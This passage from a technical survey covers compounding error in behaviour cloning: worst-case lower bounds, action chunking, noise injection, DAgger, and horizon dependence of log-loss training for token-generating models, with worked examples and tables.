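With u and v at zero, both systems settle to zero. In the flipping system, q becomes zero after one step, and p then changes sign and shrinks by an eighth at each step. In the drifting system, p grows at first but pushes q below zero, and the negative q then brings p back down. Starting from p = 1 and q = 0, p rises to about 1.7 and is down to 0.07 after 20 steps.

Each system has its own expert, which brings any state to zero in one step. The drifting system's expert uses u = −1.5p − 0.75q and v = 0.75p. The flipping system's expert uses u = 0.875p − 0.75q and v = 0.

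All the demonstrations start with p = 0. From there both experts choose u = −0.75q and v = 0, and both systems go to zero and stay there. The two systems produce identical demonstrations, so even an unlimited number would not be enough to tell the systems apart.

A linear policy that reproduces these recordings must have the form u = ap − 0.75q and v = bp, where the data leave a and b open. The terms in q cancel, so each step multiplies p by 1.5 + a in the drifting system and by a − 0.875 in the flipping system. Some possible choices of a give these factors:

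| Choice of a | Drifting system | Flipping system |
|---|---|---|
| −1.5 (drifting system's expert) | 0 | −2.375 |
| −0.3125 | 1.1875 | −1.1875 |
| 0 | 1.5 | −0.875 |
| 0.875 (flipping system's expert) | 2.375 | 0 |

p shrinks in the drifting system only if a is between −2.5 and −0.5, and in the flipping system only if a is between −0.125 and 1.875. These ranges don't overlap, so every choice of a makes p grow in at least one of the systems. The best compromise is a = −0.3125, which makes p grow by a factor of 1.1875 per step in both. Simchowitz and colleagues state a slightly weaker bound of 1.125, but even at that rate an error of one millimetre grows to 36 centimetres after 50 steps.

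Without control, the drifting system is stable only because q pulls p back, and the demonstrated action, −0.75q, cancels that pull. The expert stays stable because it also applies −1.5p. Since p is zero in every recording, the clone learns to apply −0.75q but not the −1.5p correction that makes it safe. A policy that did nothing would be stable in both systems, but it would not reproduce the demonstrated actions.

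### From the pair to the general bounds

The pair alone does not harm a run that starts with p = 0, because nothing pushes p away from zero. Simchowitz and colleagues therefore add a second region of states, where half of all runs start and the expert's action follows an unknown curved function. A learning algorithm can estimate this function from n demonstrations only up to some error. That error moves p slightly away from zero on the first step, and the pair then multiplies that deviation.

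Their Theorem 1 makes this precise for a family of environments and experts that are all smooth and deterministic. It assumes incremental stability in both of the senses that *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) distinguishes. The environment is stable in open loop, when it runs on fixed sequences of actions, and it is also stable in closed loop with the expert. Let ε_n be the error on the expert's states that the best algorithm can guarantee from n demonstrations, up to a constant factor. Then for any algorithm that returns smooth and "simply stochastic" policies, some member of the family gives an execution error of at least a constant times

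1.05^H ε_n,

where H is the horizon. The growth stops at a cap, which is lower for policies that change more abruptly. *Simply stochastic* policies may add random noise to their actions, but the noise must have the same distribution in every state.

The factor 1.05^H doubles about every 14 steps, while ε_n falls only as a power of n. If ε_n is proportional to 1/n, keeping the bound constant requires doubling the number of demonstrations for every 14 steps added to the task. The theorem applies however the algorithm uses the data, whether by behaviour cloning or by reinforcement learning from recorded data, even with a known cost, provided the algorithm has no further contact with the environment or the expert. Theorem 2 adds that, in tasks where the expert's own cost is always zero, the large errors occur with at least some fixed probability, so they are not confined to rare accidents.

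The proof relies on the restrictions on the policy. A smooth policy is nearly linear close to zero, so the argument about a applies to it. Noise with the same distribution everywhere cancels out between two runs that receive the same random draws. The policy must also respond only to the current state, without a clock or a memory. With a clock, it could use the drifting system's expert on odd steps and the flipping system's expert on even steps. In either system, p would then return to zero within two steps, after growing by a factor of at most 2.375. With a memory, the policy could identify which system it was in by comparing p before and after one step.

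Simchowitz and colleagues confirm that their construction does not apply to policies of these kinds. Their Theorem 3 extends part of the result to smooth policies whose noise varies with the state. For these policies, the error either grows exponentially or falls more slowly with extra data than the error on the expert's states. The theorem's error measure gives extra weight to rare, large failures.

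Theorem 4 drops all restrictions on the policy, so it also covers abrupt, random and history-dependent policies, but it allows the environment to be unstable in open loop. The expert still stabilises the environment. For every algorithm, some member of the family gives an execution error of at least a constant times 2^H ε_n, up to a fixed cap. The theorem requires H to be at most ½e^(d/8), where d is the number of state dimensions, so a horizon of 1,000 steps needs at least 61 dimensions. Some such condition is necessary because in one dimension a policy can try the possible corrections in turn.

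These theorems are worst-case results. They show that the algorithm fails on some task in a specially built family, but not how common such tasks are. In Pfrommer and colleagues' tests on a simulated swimming robot, where the expert is very robust, plain cloning performed nearly as well as the expert with every number of demonstrations they tried.

The bounds also apply only when the dynamics are unknown. If the algorithm had access to the dynamics, it could consider only policies that form a stable loop with the environment. The bound for stable agent loops would then apply, although the search might take impractically long. In the challenging pair, a single trial from a state where p is nonzero would be enough to identify the system. Demonstrations that vary enough in every direction also avoid the problem, as do tasks with discrete actions. In those tasks, the error grows at most polynomially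 with the horizon if the clone usually picks exactly the expert's action.

### Random actions against trained policies

Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated their construction, using the drifting system with μ = 1/8, which slows the growth. They trained neural networks on 8,192 demonstrations and let them act for up to 32 steps. They scored each run by its largest value of p, which stays at zero under the expert.

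The plain clone's error grew steadily with the length of the run. Diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise from a random start, did better, and they improved further when they executed several actions at a time. But random actions beat every learned policy, and so did doing nothing. The error from random actions was larger at first, but it levelled off while the learned policies' error kept growing.

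Random actions do well because they don't depend on the state, so they leave the environment's own feedback loop unchanged. In this version, disturbances in that loop eventually fade by about 6 per cent per step. Each random action adds a new disturbance of similar size, but the total stays bounded, as it does for the van with λ = 0.9. A clone that cancels the pull from q without adding a correction for p multiplies any slip by 1.125 at each step, or by a factor of 43 over 32 steps.

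The clone's error in execution also rose during training while its error on held-out demonstrations fell. This fits the same explanation, because a clone that copies the cancellation more accurately removes more of the environment's own pull. Someone who picked the checkpoint with the best validation score would therefore have picked a bad one. Random actions do better only on the size of p, and would score badly on any test of whether the policy does what the expert does.

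More ordinary simulated robots show milder versions of the problem. Tu and colleagues cloned an expert controller that made a four-legged robot walk sideways for up to 1,000 steps while random forces pushed it. Higher speeds made the robot less stable under the expert's control. Extra demonstrations reduced the clone's deviation from the expert in the states it reached at 0.2 metres per second, but not at 0.3 or 0.4.

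Goyal measured how small deviations develop in manipulation tasks when the policy can react to them. Goyal slightly changed one action, then let the trained policy choose a new action at every later step. The disturbed and undisturbed runs used the same random draws, so only that change separated them. The policy's reactions did not consistently shrink the gap between the runs. In states where the gap grew when the robot carried out its planned actions without reacting, letting the policy react rarely made the gap clearly shrink. Goyal tested diffusion policies and a large pretrained robot model, so the weakness is not confined to the simple clones of Theorem 1. However, the measurements covered only 24 steps at a time, and they don't establish that the gap would keep growing exponentially over a whole task.

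## Which changes to training or execution restore a bound?

Researchers have tried to keep clones from forming unstable loops by making them react less often and by giving them information about states just off the expert's path. Reacting less often helps only if the environment is stable when left alone.

### Playing several actions without feedback

An agent that uses *action chunking* predicts several actions from one state and carries them all out before reacting to another state. This can help in the challenging pair, where the environment is stable in open loop and the clone's own feedback makes errors grow. Control engineers tend to distrust chunking because feedback normally corrects errors.

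Suppose the clone is in the drifting system but has wrongly settled on the flipping system's expert, so each of its reactions multiplies p by 2.375. It fills a chunk by simulating the flipping system, where the first action brings the state to zero, so the remaining actions in the chunk are all zero. In the drifting system, the first action still amplifies p, but the system then runs without further input. In a long chunk, p peaks at about 3.2 times its starting value and then falls until the clone next reacts.

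| Steps per chunk | Factor on p per chunk | Factor on p over 48 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | about 10^18 |
| 4 | 3.1 | about 670,000 |
| 8 | 1.8 | 38 |
| 12 | 0.86 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.36 | 0.05 |

From 12 steps upwards the error shrinks, although the clone still has the wrong model of its environment.

A short calculation shows why this works in general. Let two runs of the clone start a chunk of ℓ steps with a gap g between them. If both received the same actions, a stable environment would reduce the gap to at most Cρ^ℓ g by the end of the chunk. In fact they receive different actions. But if each chunk comes from simulating some stable loop, the simulated runs converge, and so do their actions. The actions k steps into the chunk differ by at most KCρ^k g, where K is, as before, the limit on how sharply the policy reacts to the state. Adding up the effects of these differences gives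 a gap at the end of the chunk of at most

(Cρ^ℓ + KC²ℓρ^(ℓ−1)) g.

The bracket may be well above 1 for short chunks, but the powers of ρ eventually make it small as chunks get longer. With C = 1 and ρ = 0.9, it falls below 1 at a chunk length of 35 steps if K is 1, 63 if K is 10, and 88 if K is 100. A clone that reacts ten times as strongly therefore needs only 25 to 28 more steps per chunk.

Zhang and colleagues prove stability under a condition of the same form. If the chunk is longer than the logarithm of a polynomial in C and K, divided by log(1/ρ), the clone's loop is incrementally stable with rate √ρ, whether or not the simulated environment resembles the real one. They measure error as the sum of squared gaps in state and action, capped at one per step. They prove that this sum is at most a constant multiple of the squared error on the expert's states, and the constant does not depend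 on the horizon.

The condition applies to the number of actions the agent executes, not the number it predicts. An agent that predicts 16 actions, executes one and then predicts again chooses every action from the current state. It therefore belongs in the first row of the table, and the lower bounds for smooth policies apply to it.

Zhang and colleagues trained networks on 100 runs of a six-dimensional version of the drifting system, with chunks of 1 to 16 steps. Every network matched the recordings almost perfectly, but the one-step network's error grew exponentially during execution. Longer chunks reduced the growth, even though the training did not enforce the theorem's requirement that chunks come from a stable simulation.

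They also tested chunking on tool_hang, a task from the robomimic benchmark in which a simulated robot arm assembles a small stand and hangs a tool on it. The expert was a trained network that received the full state and responded to it deterministically, so neither hidden information nor varied strategies could explain any benefit from chunking. With 100 demonstrations, executing slightly longer chunks raised the success rate sharply, while predicting more actions without executing more had only a small effect. Success fell again for the longest chunks. At 20 actions a second, a chunk of 32 actions leaves the robot without feedback for 1.6 seconds.

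### Where a stable open loop comes from

Few robots are stable if a policy drives their motors directly. In tool_hang, the policy chose positions for the gripper, and a fast low-level controller moved the arm towards them. Suppose such a controller covers half the remaining distance at each step. Two grippers that start ten centimetres apart and receive the same target will be five centimetres apart after one step and two and a half after the next. The controller is part of the policy's environment, so that environment contracts even before the policy is trained.

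In *Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning*, Block and colleagues (2023) base their guarantees on this arrangement. Simchowitz and colleagues describe the method as a complex recipe, because it combines a hierarchy of stabilising controllers with targeted data augmentation. It also requires demonstrations in a form that the low-level controller can track. The controller may steady the arm without steadying the objects the arm handles.

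The benefit disappears without such a controller. Zhang and colleagues tried chunking on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner whose policy controls the joints directly, and performance collapsed. The runner is unstable without feedback, so an error made early in a chunk grows until the next observation.

Even with a contracting controller, a proven bound may be too loose to guarantee success. In *Factored Diffusion Policies*, Mitra, Yuceel and colleagues (2026) assume such a controller for a simulated racing drone and derive a radius within which the drone stays close to a reference flight. The radius depends on the learned policy's errors and outside disturbances. If the reference flight clears every gate by at least this radius, the drone also passes through every gate. In their experiments, the drone passed 26 of 30 gates on combinations of track and gate size absent from training,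 but the proven radius was larger than the gates allowed. They use the radius as a diagnostic, not as a guarantee of success.

### Matching the expert's slope

If the environment is unstable in open loop, the clone needs the right feedback. By the earlier analysis, the clone's deviation near the expert's path should grow by less than (1−ρ)/C per unit of distance. Pfrommer and colleagues aim at this directly in TaSIL by training the clone to match the derivatives of the expert's policy as well as its actions. The first derivative is the rate at which the expert's action changes with the state.

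Take the van with C = 1 and ρ = 0.9. Let the clone match the expert's action on the path to within one centimetre and its slope to within 0.02, and let the difference in slope change by at most 0.2 per metre. The deviation at a distance of g metres from the path is then at most

0.01 + 0.02g + 0.1g².

The condition for staying within η of the path allows a deviation of 0.1η. At η = 0.16 the formula gives just under 0.016, so the gap stays within 16 centimetres however long the drive is.

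The drawback is that someone has to supply the derivatives. If the expert is a controller or a neural network, a program can compute them. A human driver can show which way to steer from a given position, but not how quickly the steering would change with position.

### Disturbing the expert on purpose

Examples can also supply derivatives. In *noise injection*, a random disturbance changes the expert's action before it reaches the motors, but the recording keeps the action the expert chose. The disturbance moves the system off its usual path, and the next recorded action is the expert's response from there. In the challenging pair, any disturbance that makes p nonzero records the −1.5p correction that the clean demonstrations lacked.

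Larger disturbances make the estimate of the slope more accurate. Suppose the clone of the van's controller matches it to within one centimetre both in the middle of the lane and 40 centimetres to one side. If the difference between them changes linearly between those positions, its slope is at most two centimetres in 40, or 0.05, which gives the 20-centimetre ceiling in the earlier table. If the noise had moved the van only ten centimetres, the same accuracy would allow a slope of up to 0.2, and there would be no ceiling.

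The recordings have to contain the intended actions. On HalfCheetah, Zhang and colleagues applied disturbances of about 0.4 to controls that range from −1 to 1. Clones trained on the intended actions improved, while clones trained on the disturbed ones performed extremely badly.

Noisy runs alone are also not enough. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the expert brings the state to zero in one step and holds it there. With noise, each step takes the state somewhere in a ball around zero, and when the action has many components, the state rarely lands near the centre. In 20 dimensions, only about one in a million points drawn uniformly from a ball lies within half the radius from the centre. A clone can therefore agree with the expert on every noisy recording and still act wrongly at zero, where the undisturbed expert spends nearly all its time. A single clean run would expose this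 error, whereas adding more noisy runs barely helps.

Their theorem therefore uses an even mixture of clean and noisy runs. It assumes that the expert's closed loop has exponential incremental stability, that the expert, the environment and the clone all respond smoothly, and that the noise level σ stays below a limit set by that smoothness. The environment may be unstable. The clone's total squared gap is then at most C·T/σ² times its squared error on the mixed recordings, where T is the horizon and C is a constant. So the bound grows linearly with the horizon, not exponentially. Under mild further conditions on the error distribution, the horizon affects only a term that becomes negligible as the error shrinks.

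Simple, unshaped noise is enough because the clone's mistakes affect the state only through its actions. To a first approximation, the gap can open only in directions that actions can push the state, and noise added to the actions pushes the state in those same directions. The noise has the most effect where the loop amplifies actions most, which is also where mistakes would grow fastest. The clone needs little data where the noise has little effect, because mistakes have little effect there too.

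Adding noise still means disturbing a working expert, which is harder to accept on a public road than in a simulator. Zhang and colleagues caution that such noise may be unsuitable for highly dexterous robots. The smoothness assumption also excludes some common experts, such as controllers that replan at each step and can switch abruptly between plans.

### When the expert's own runs vary enough

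Sometimes the demonstrations already contain the variety that noise would add. Simchowitz and colleagues call data *well-spread* if, at each step after the first, the expert's states have a probability density whose logarithm changes gradually within some convex region, and the states rarely fall outside that region or close to its edge. Wherever the expert goes, it then also visits nearby states in every direction, so a clone that fits the demonstrations well on average can't be badly wrong very close to the recorded states.

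Their Theorem 5 applies to plain cloning with such data. It requires a stable loop under the expert, smooth policies of limited size and a small enough error on the expert's states. The execution error is then at most

c H d C²/(1−ρ)²

times the sum of the error on the expert's states and √κ. Here H is the horizon, d is the number of state dimensions, κ is the probability of a state outside the region or near its edge, and c is d(8 + 16B² + 16β²), with B and β limiting the size and curvature of the policies. The environment need not be stable in open loop.

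The bound rules out exponential growth, but it is very loose. With ten dimensions, C, B and β equal to 1, and ρ = 0.9, it allows 400,000 times the error for each step of the task. More demonstrations do not remove the √κ term. The bound also requires the states to vary in every direction, whereas the noise-injection theorem requires variation only in the directions that actions can readily influence. The challenging pair fails this requirement completely, because p is zero in every recording.

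### Asking the expert about the learner's own states

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, in 2011. In the first round, the expert performs the task and a policy learns to copy it. In each later round, the latest policy performs the task, the expert gives the action it would have taken in every state the policy reached, and a new policy trains on these examples and all the earlier ones. After the last round, the designer keeps the policy that did best in validation. Early policies can make mistakes that lead to states a better policy would never visit, so the expert may take over some steps in the first rounds.

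This method measures the per-step deviation in the states the agent itself reaches, as the recursion for the van requires. Ross and colleagues' guarantee uses u, the most that one departure from the expert's action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. Let ε be the error of the best single policy on all the states collected. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, some policy in the sequence exceeds the expert's total cost by at most uTε plus a constant. Plain cloning with error ε on the expert's states can exceed it by T²ε.

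With a horizon of 1,000 steps, an error rate of one in a thousand and costs between 0 and 1 per step, T²ε is 1,000, which is the largest possible total cost, so the bound rules nothing out. If u is 10, uTε is only 10. Ross and colleagues note that u stays small when the expert recovers from a mistake within a few steps. If the effect of a deviation shrinks by a factor of 0.9 per step under the expert's control, u is on the order of 1/(1−0.9), or 10, the same factor that appears in the van's ceiling. If the expert can't recover, u may be as large as the horizon, and the guarantee is then no better than plain cloning's.

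This version of the guarantee needs care with steering commands and other continuous actions because it counts any difference from the expert's action as an error. Simchowitz and colleagues show that a clone can be very close to the expert on average while almost never matching it exactly. But Ross and colleagues also give a version for tasks in which the training loss itself limits the cost.

DAgger needs an expert who stays available throughout training and can choose the right action for a state without being in control. It also lets unfinished policies act, which may be expensive or dangerous. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) keeps the expert in control and adds noise to the expert's actions. It still works in rounds, adjusting the noise between them based on the current policy's errors.

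Zhang and colleagues compared DAgger and DART with simple noise injection on HalfCheetah and on Humanoid, a simulated human body that can fall over. Each run lasted up to 300 steps. Noise injection collected its demonstrations in one round, while DAgger and DART divided the same number into five. On HalfCheetah, noise injection matched both methods when the noise was strong enough. On Humanoid, it helped reliably at noise levels that still let the expert complete about 80 per cent of the possible steps. DAgger sometimes did worse because its early policies performed poorly, and DART sometimes did worse because it shaped the noise too aggressively. For these two simulated bodies, training did not need to include observations of the learner's own mistakes.

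### How much of chunking's success is about compounding error?

Most recent robot policies execute actions in chunks. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that chunks help mainly by compensating for the policy's lack of memory, rather than by limiting compounding error, which is the usual explanation. Human demonstrators act on what they remember, while most robot policies receive only the last one or two camera frames. For example, a person might pause for ten steps to line up a part and then move on. A policy that receives two nearly identical frames can't tell how long it has been waiting, so it may move too early or wait until time runs out. If it executes the whole pause as one chunk, it doesn't need to track how long it has waited.

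Zeng and colleagues tested this on a simulated task in which a robot screws a leg into a table top. Their policies received two frames, predicted 15 actions and executed between one and 15 of them. One scripted expert chose its actions using only the current and previous states. Policies trained on 200 of its demonstrations did best when they executed one action at a time. Zeng and colleagues then gave the script hidden plans, waits of up to 16 steps and repeated attempts at alignment. Policies trained on these demonstrations did best when they executed an intermediate number of actions at a time, as did policies trained on human demonstrations. The researchers found the same contrast between human experts and experts without memory on three other tasks.

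Zeng and colleagues then tried to reduce compounding error directly. With only 100 demonstrations from the expert without memory, the best chunk length was four, which suggests that compounding error does matter when data are scarce. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 200 to 1,000 shifted the preference only slightly further towards short chunks. They also ran three rounds of a DAgger variant, in which a person marked where each failed run went wrong and the expert took over from there. This shifted the preference slightly for the expert without memory and not noticeably for the expert with memory. Noise injection raised some success rates but produced no clear shift, although they don't consider that a clean test.

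These results conflict with the tool_hang experiment, where long chunks helped even though the expert had no memory. Zeng and colleagues suggest that Zhang and colleagues used too little data, which would fit their own result with 100 demonstrations. They also suggest that the expert succeeded only about 70 per cent of the time, and that keeping only its successful runs made its behaviour depend on history. The claim about history is doubtful, because a deterministic expert that responds only to the current state takes the same action in that state no matter which runs the researchers keep.

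The conflict may also have arisen because the environments in Zeng and colleagues' four simulated tasks did not contract in open loop, which the chunking theorem requires. The actions in all four tasks were displacements or velocities, and two grippers that receive the same displacement stay the same distance apart instead of converging.

In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) separate the possible causes differently, by testing *delayed* policies, which choose a new action at every step but base it on an observation from several steps earlier. On 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, one-step policies succeeded in 68.9 per cent of runs, chunked policies in 89.2 per cent and delayed policies in 94.0 per cent. Much of the benefit of chunking therefore doesn't require committing to a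 whole sequence of actions.

An old observation can help because the robot had strayed less from the demonstrations when it made that observation. Lazzati and colleagues prove this for environments that don't amplify gaps but may not shrink them. Over H steps, a one-step clone's error can grow like 2^H, while chunking and delay by k steps both reduce the growth to at most (k+1)^(H/k). Over 100 steps with k = 10, that is about 26 billion instead of 10^30. Both figures are too large to be useful guarantees, which shows how heavily Zhang and colleagues' horizon-free bound depends on assuming a contracting environment.

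Delay accounted for half of the gain from chunking on Tool Hang with human demonstrations, where one-step policies succeeded in 28.0 per cent of runs, delayed policies in 51.6 per cent and chunked policies in 75.2 per cent. A policy that picked a random delay at each step reached 71.8 per cent. Lazzati and colleagues conclude that a chunked policy also works like an ensemble, since it has learned to predict the same action from several different moments. They found little relation between how strongly a task's demonstrations depended on history and how much chunking helped, which counts against memory as the whole explanation. But they used 50 demonstrations per task, and Zeng and colleagues also found that compounding error mattered with such small amounts of data.

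Of the two explanations, compounding error depends on the clone's λ in the bound ε/(1−λ), while an expert's hidden memory raises ε. If the expert acts differently on two occasions that look identical to the clone, the clone can't match it on both, however much data it trains on, and a contracting loop only limits the resulting error.

Zeng and colleagues' own remedy is to give the policy more frames. In the table-leg task with 1,000 demonstrations from the script with memory, the best policies received 12 to 20 frames, executed fewer than four actions at a time and succeeded in 93.2 per cent of runs. The best two-frame policy executed six at a time and reached 90.6 per cent. They also trained a real two-armed robot to tip exactly one pill out of a bottle, with 20 trials per setting:

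| Frames received | 2 actions executed | 4 actions executed | 8 actions executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60% | 75% |
| 8 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| 12 | 75% | 70% | 60% |

The margins of error are wide, and those for the 90 and 75 per cent results overlap. Still, the advantage shifted from long chunks to short ones once the policy had eight frames of history, and the same shift occurred in a second task, sliding a paper slip into a small bag. Success fell at 12 frames in the pill task, probably because a longer history makes the policy more likely to receive an input unlike anything in its training data.

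## What changes when the actions are discrete, as in text?

So far an action has been a quantity such as a steering command, and each deviation has had a size in centimetres. A language model's actions are *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. A wrong token has no natural size, because the agent either picks the token the baseline would have picked or picks another one. Contraction therefore has no small errors to shrink, but a learner can now go for long stretches without making any error.

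### Matching the expert exactly

Suppose an expert brakes whenever a distance between 0 and 1 is below some threshold. A learner sees n random distances and the expert's decision for each. The threshold must lie between the longest distance at which the expert braked and the shortest at which it didn't. These two distances are about 2/n apart on average, so a learner that guesses the midpoint disagrees with the expert in at most about one new case in n. With 1,000 examples, it matches the expert exactly in at least about 99.9 per cent of new cases.

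Simchowitz and colleagues analyze the case where the expert answers with a real number instead of a discrete choice. If the answer changes gradually with the input, a learner given n noiseless examples gets within about 1/n of it, but in the worst case has zero probability of matching it exactly.

Most theory for discrete actions uses *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same outcome. If two deterministic controllers give steering commands a thousandth of a millimetre apart, the total variation distance between their actions is 1. *Tight Performance Guarantees of Imitator Policies with Continuous Actions* (2022) therefore argues against applying the discrete bounds to robots, because training can make the squared error tiny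 without guaranteeing anything about total variation. The distance is informative for tokens, because if the expert always picks one particular token, it equals the clone's probability of picking any other.

### From a single wrong token to εH²

Let the expert be deterministic, let each of H steps cost between 0 and 1, and let ε be the clone's average probability of disagreeing with the expert in the expert's own states. Start the expert and the clone in the same state and give both the same chance events in the environment. Their runs coincide until the clone first picks a different action. Until then the clone is in the expert's states, so the probability that the first disagreement comes at step t is at most the clone's error at step t. These errors add up to εH over the whole run. After a disagreement the recordings say nothing about what the clone will do, and it may lose one unit at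 every remaining step, or H at most. The expected extra cost is therefore at most

εH × H = εH².

Ross and Bagnell published this bound in 2010. If the error is the same at every step and disagreements are rare, the first disagreement comes halfway through on average, and the bound falls to about half of εH². *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the same count and attributes the square to the learner's inability to recover from mistakes. Unlike the exponential growth in the challenging pair, this growth is limited, because a wrong token can at most ruin the rest of the run.

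The square is real in some tasks. Ross and colleagues credit Kääriäinen with a sequence-prediction example, and a very simple task reproduces its formula. A learner has to keep repeating one symbol, A or B. Given the previous symbol, it copies it with probability 1 − ε and switches otherwise. In a test on correct text, it makes an average of εH mistakes. When it generates text itself, it copies its own last symbol, so one switch makes every later symbol wrong until it happens to switch again. The expected number of wrong symbols is

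H/2 − (1 − (1−2ε)^(H+1))/(4ε) + 1/2.

With ε at one in a thousand and H at 1,000, that comes to about 284 wrong symbols, compared with one in the test.

### When recovery makes the cost linear

DAgger's guarantee includes a number u, the most that one departure can add to the total loss if the expert then takes over. *Recoverability* means that u stays small.

The proof is the one for stable agent loops with the roles reversed: in run k the agent acts for the first k steps and the expert acts from then on. Two neighbouring runs differ only in who acts at one step, in a state that the agent has reached. A disagreement there raises the cost by at most u, because the expert acts for the rest of both runs. With an average disagreement of ε, the H steps add up to

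uεH.

When u doesn't grow with the horizon, the extra cost is linear in H.

Here ε is the agent's error in the states the agent itself reaches. If ε is instead measured on the states in the expert's recordings, the expert's ability to recover doesn't help the clone, because the clone has to recover from its own slips. Simchowitz and colleagues show that in this case the extra cost is at most BεH, provided the remaining cost under the clone's control never exceeds B, whatever action it starts with. These two ways of bounding the extra cost are the same as for steering.

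### Log-loss and whole runs

Over runs of 1,000 steps, an average error rate of one in a thousand can come from very different distributions of errors. If the errors are independent, about 63 per cent of runs contain at least one, and each of those runs may go wrong from there. If instead the clone errs at every step of one run in a thousand and never in the others, 99.9 per cent of runs contain no errors. A loss that counts wrong actions has the same average value in both cases.

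Language models train on a different loss, the *log-loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Adding logarithms multiplies probabilities, so the log-loss summed over a run depends on the probability that the model gives to the expert's entire sequence of actions. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, use this to remove the horizon from the bound. Suppose that the total reward for a run lies between 0 and R, that the expert is deterministic, and that it is one of N policies the learner can choose from. After n demonstrations, with probability at least 1 − p, the clone's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most

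8R log(2N/p)/n.

With a million candidate policies, 10,000 demonstrations and p = 0.05, the shortfall is at most 1.4 per cent of R, regardless of the task's length. The standard analysis of a loss that counts wrong actions gives a bound larger by a factor of order H, and Foster and colleagues note that this bound cannot be improved for that loss.

The proof bounds the probability that the clone and the expert disagree anywhere in a run, because the clone can lose reward only in runs where they do, and it can lose at most R. This probability is the same whether the expert or the clone is acting, because the two runs coincide until the first disagreement. In the earlier argument, moving from the expert's states to the clone's made the bound larger, but here it does not. The last step shows that log-loss training reduces the probability in proportion to 1/n. It uses the *squared Hellinger distance*,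 the sum over all possible runs of (√p − √q)², where p and q are the probabilities that the two policies give to a run. The probability of a disagreement is at most four times this distance. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) restates the result and adds that it is tight up to constants, since for any two policies some reward function makes the shortfall about as large as the bound.

The horizon's effect on the bound depends largely on how reward is normalised. If a run earns at most one point, for finishing the task, R is 1 and adds no dependence on the horizon H. If every step can earn a point, R equals H and the bound on the shortfall is linear in H. The horizon can also enter through N. A transformer uses the same parameters at every position, so log N need not grow with length. A policy with separate parameters for each step has log N proportional to H, and with a point per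 step the bound is quadratic again. For small problems of that kind, *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) proves that knowing the environment's dynamics improves the best possible dependence to H^(3/2).

Experts that choose at random are harder to imitate, and most text comes from such experts. For them, the worst-case shortfall shrinks only as 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations, so halving it takes four times as many. If each step is worth one point, the learner needs on the order of H² runs to make meaningful progress. Foster and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable, even for a learner that can question the expert during training.

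Experiments tested clones trained to control a simulated walking robot and play an Atari game over different horizons, with reward scaled so that length alone made no difference. As the horizon grew, the shortfall for a given number of demonstrations stayed the same for the robot and shrank slightly for the Atari game. For text generated by small transformers, the shortfall was largely independent of length, though the pattern was less clear.

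### When no model in the class matches the expert

The result assumes *realizability*, meaning that the expert is among the policies the learner can choose. A small model that learns from a large one's output will usually violate this assumption, and so will a model of everything on the internet. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the best model in the class is at squared Hellinger distance m from the expert, next-token training can return a model at a squared distance of order Hm, up to a constant cap, however much data it uses.

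*Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. A model writes H binary digits after a prompt. One in every H prompts is of a rare kind, for which the right answer is all ones. For every other prompt, the digits are fair coin flips. The model has one parameter θ, between 0 and 1, which it must use for both kinds of prompt. Each digit it writes is a one with probability s(θ) after a rare prompt and s(θ/√H) after a common prompt, where s(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

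When H is 10,000, a model with θ = 0 writes every digit as a fair coin flip, which is exactly right on common prompts and wrong on one prompt in 10,000. But each rare prompt has 10,000 badly predicted digits, and their combined log-loss outweighs the small damage that a larger θ does on common prompts, so the log-loss is lowest at θ = 1. There, the probability of a one after a common prompt is only 0.5025, but over 10,000 digits this raises the expected number of ones from 5,000 to 5,025, or half a standard deviation. The total variation distance from the right distribution is about 0.2, compared with 0.0001 at θ = 0. The model also still fails on the rare prompts, because it writes a one there with probability 0.73 and will practically never produce 10,000 in a row.

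The damage occurs because the training loss adds up over the length of a run, while the harm from getting one rare prompt wrong does not. It doesn't come from the model drifting into unfamiliar text. The digits don't depend on one another, so an error in one can't cause errors in later ones.

Better training methods can reduce the factor of H. Rohatgi and colleagues show that a method called the ρ-estimator reduces it to a constant, but it requires comparing every candidate model with every other on whole runs, which is impractical for large classes. They also prove that any method that builds the model one position at a time can have a factor of order H, although their construction uses a class so close to the expert that m is only 2^(−H). For models like the one above, with binary tokens and any number of parameters, Jiang and colleagues show that an efficient algorithm achieves a factor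 of order √H. They also show that no efficient algorithm that returns a model from the class can do better in general, under a standard assumption about which problems computers can solve quickly. The effect on reward is milder, because the bound on lost reward grows with the square root of the factor. At 10,000 tokens, a factor of H multiplies the bound by 100, and a factor of √H multiplies it by 10.

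Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, argue that the factor of H is an artefact of the chosen distance. They use *KL divergence*, the average amount, in nats, by which the expert's log-probability for its own run exceeds the model's. In that measure, log-loss training comes within a constant factor of the best model in the class at any length, although the error from limited data now grows linearly with H. The theorem is correct, but its guarantee can be weak. In Jiang and colleagues' example, the rare prompts give every choice of θ a KL divergence of at least 0.31 nats, even the choice that is right 9,999 times in 10,000. A model can therefore be close to the best KL divergence and still be wrong on the common prompts.

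### Contraction for probabilities

These results all either treat a disagreement as possibly fatal or summarize the chance of recovery in a single number u. Contraction has a counterpart for random systems that tracks recovery step by step. It compares the baseline's and the agent's probability distributions over states after t steps, rather than the positions of two particular runs.

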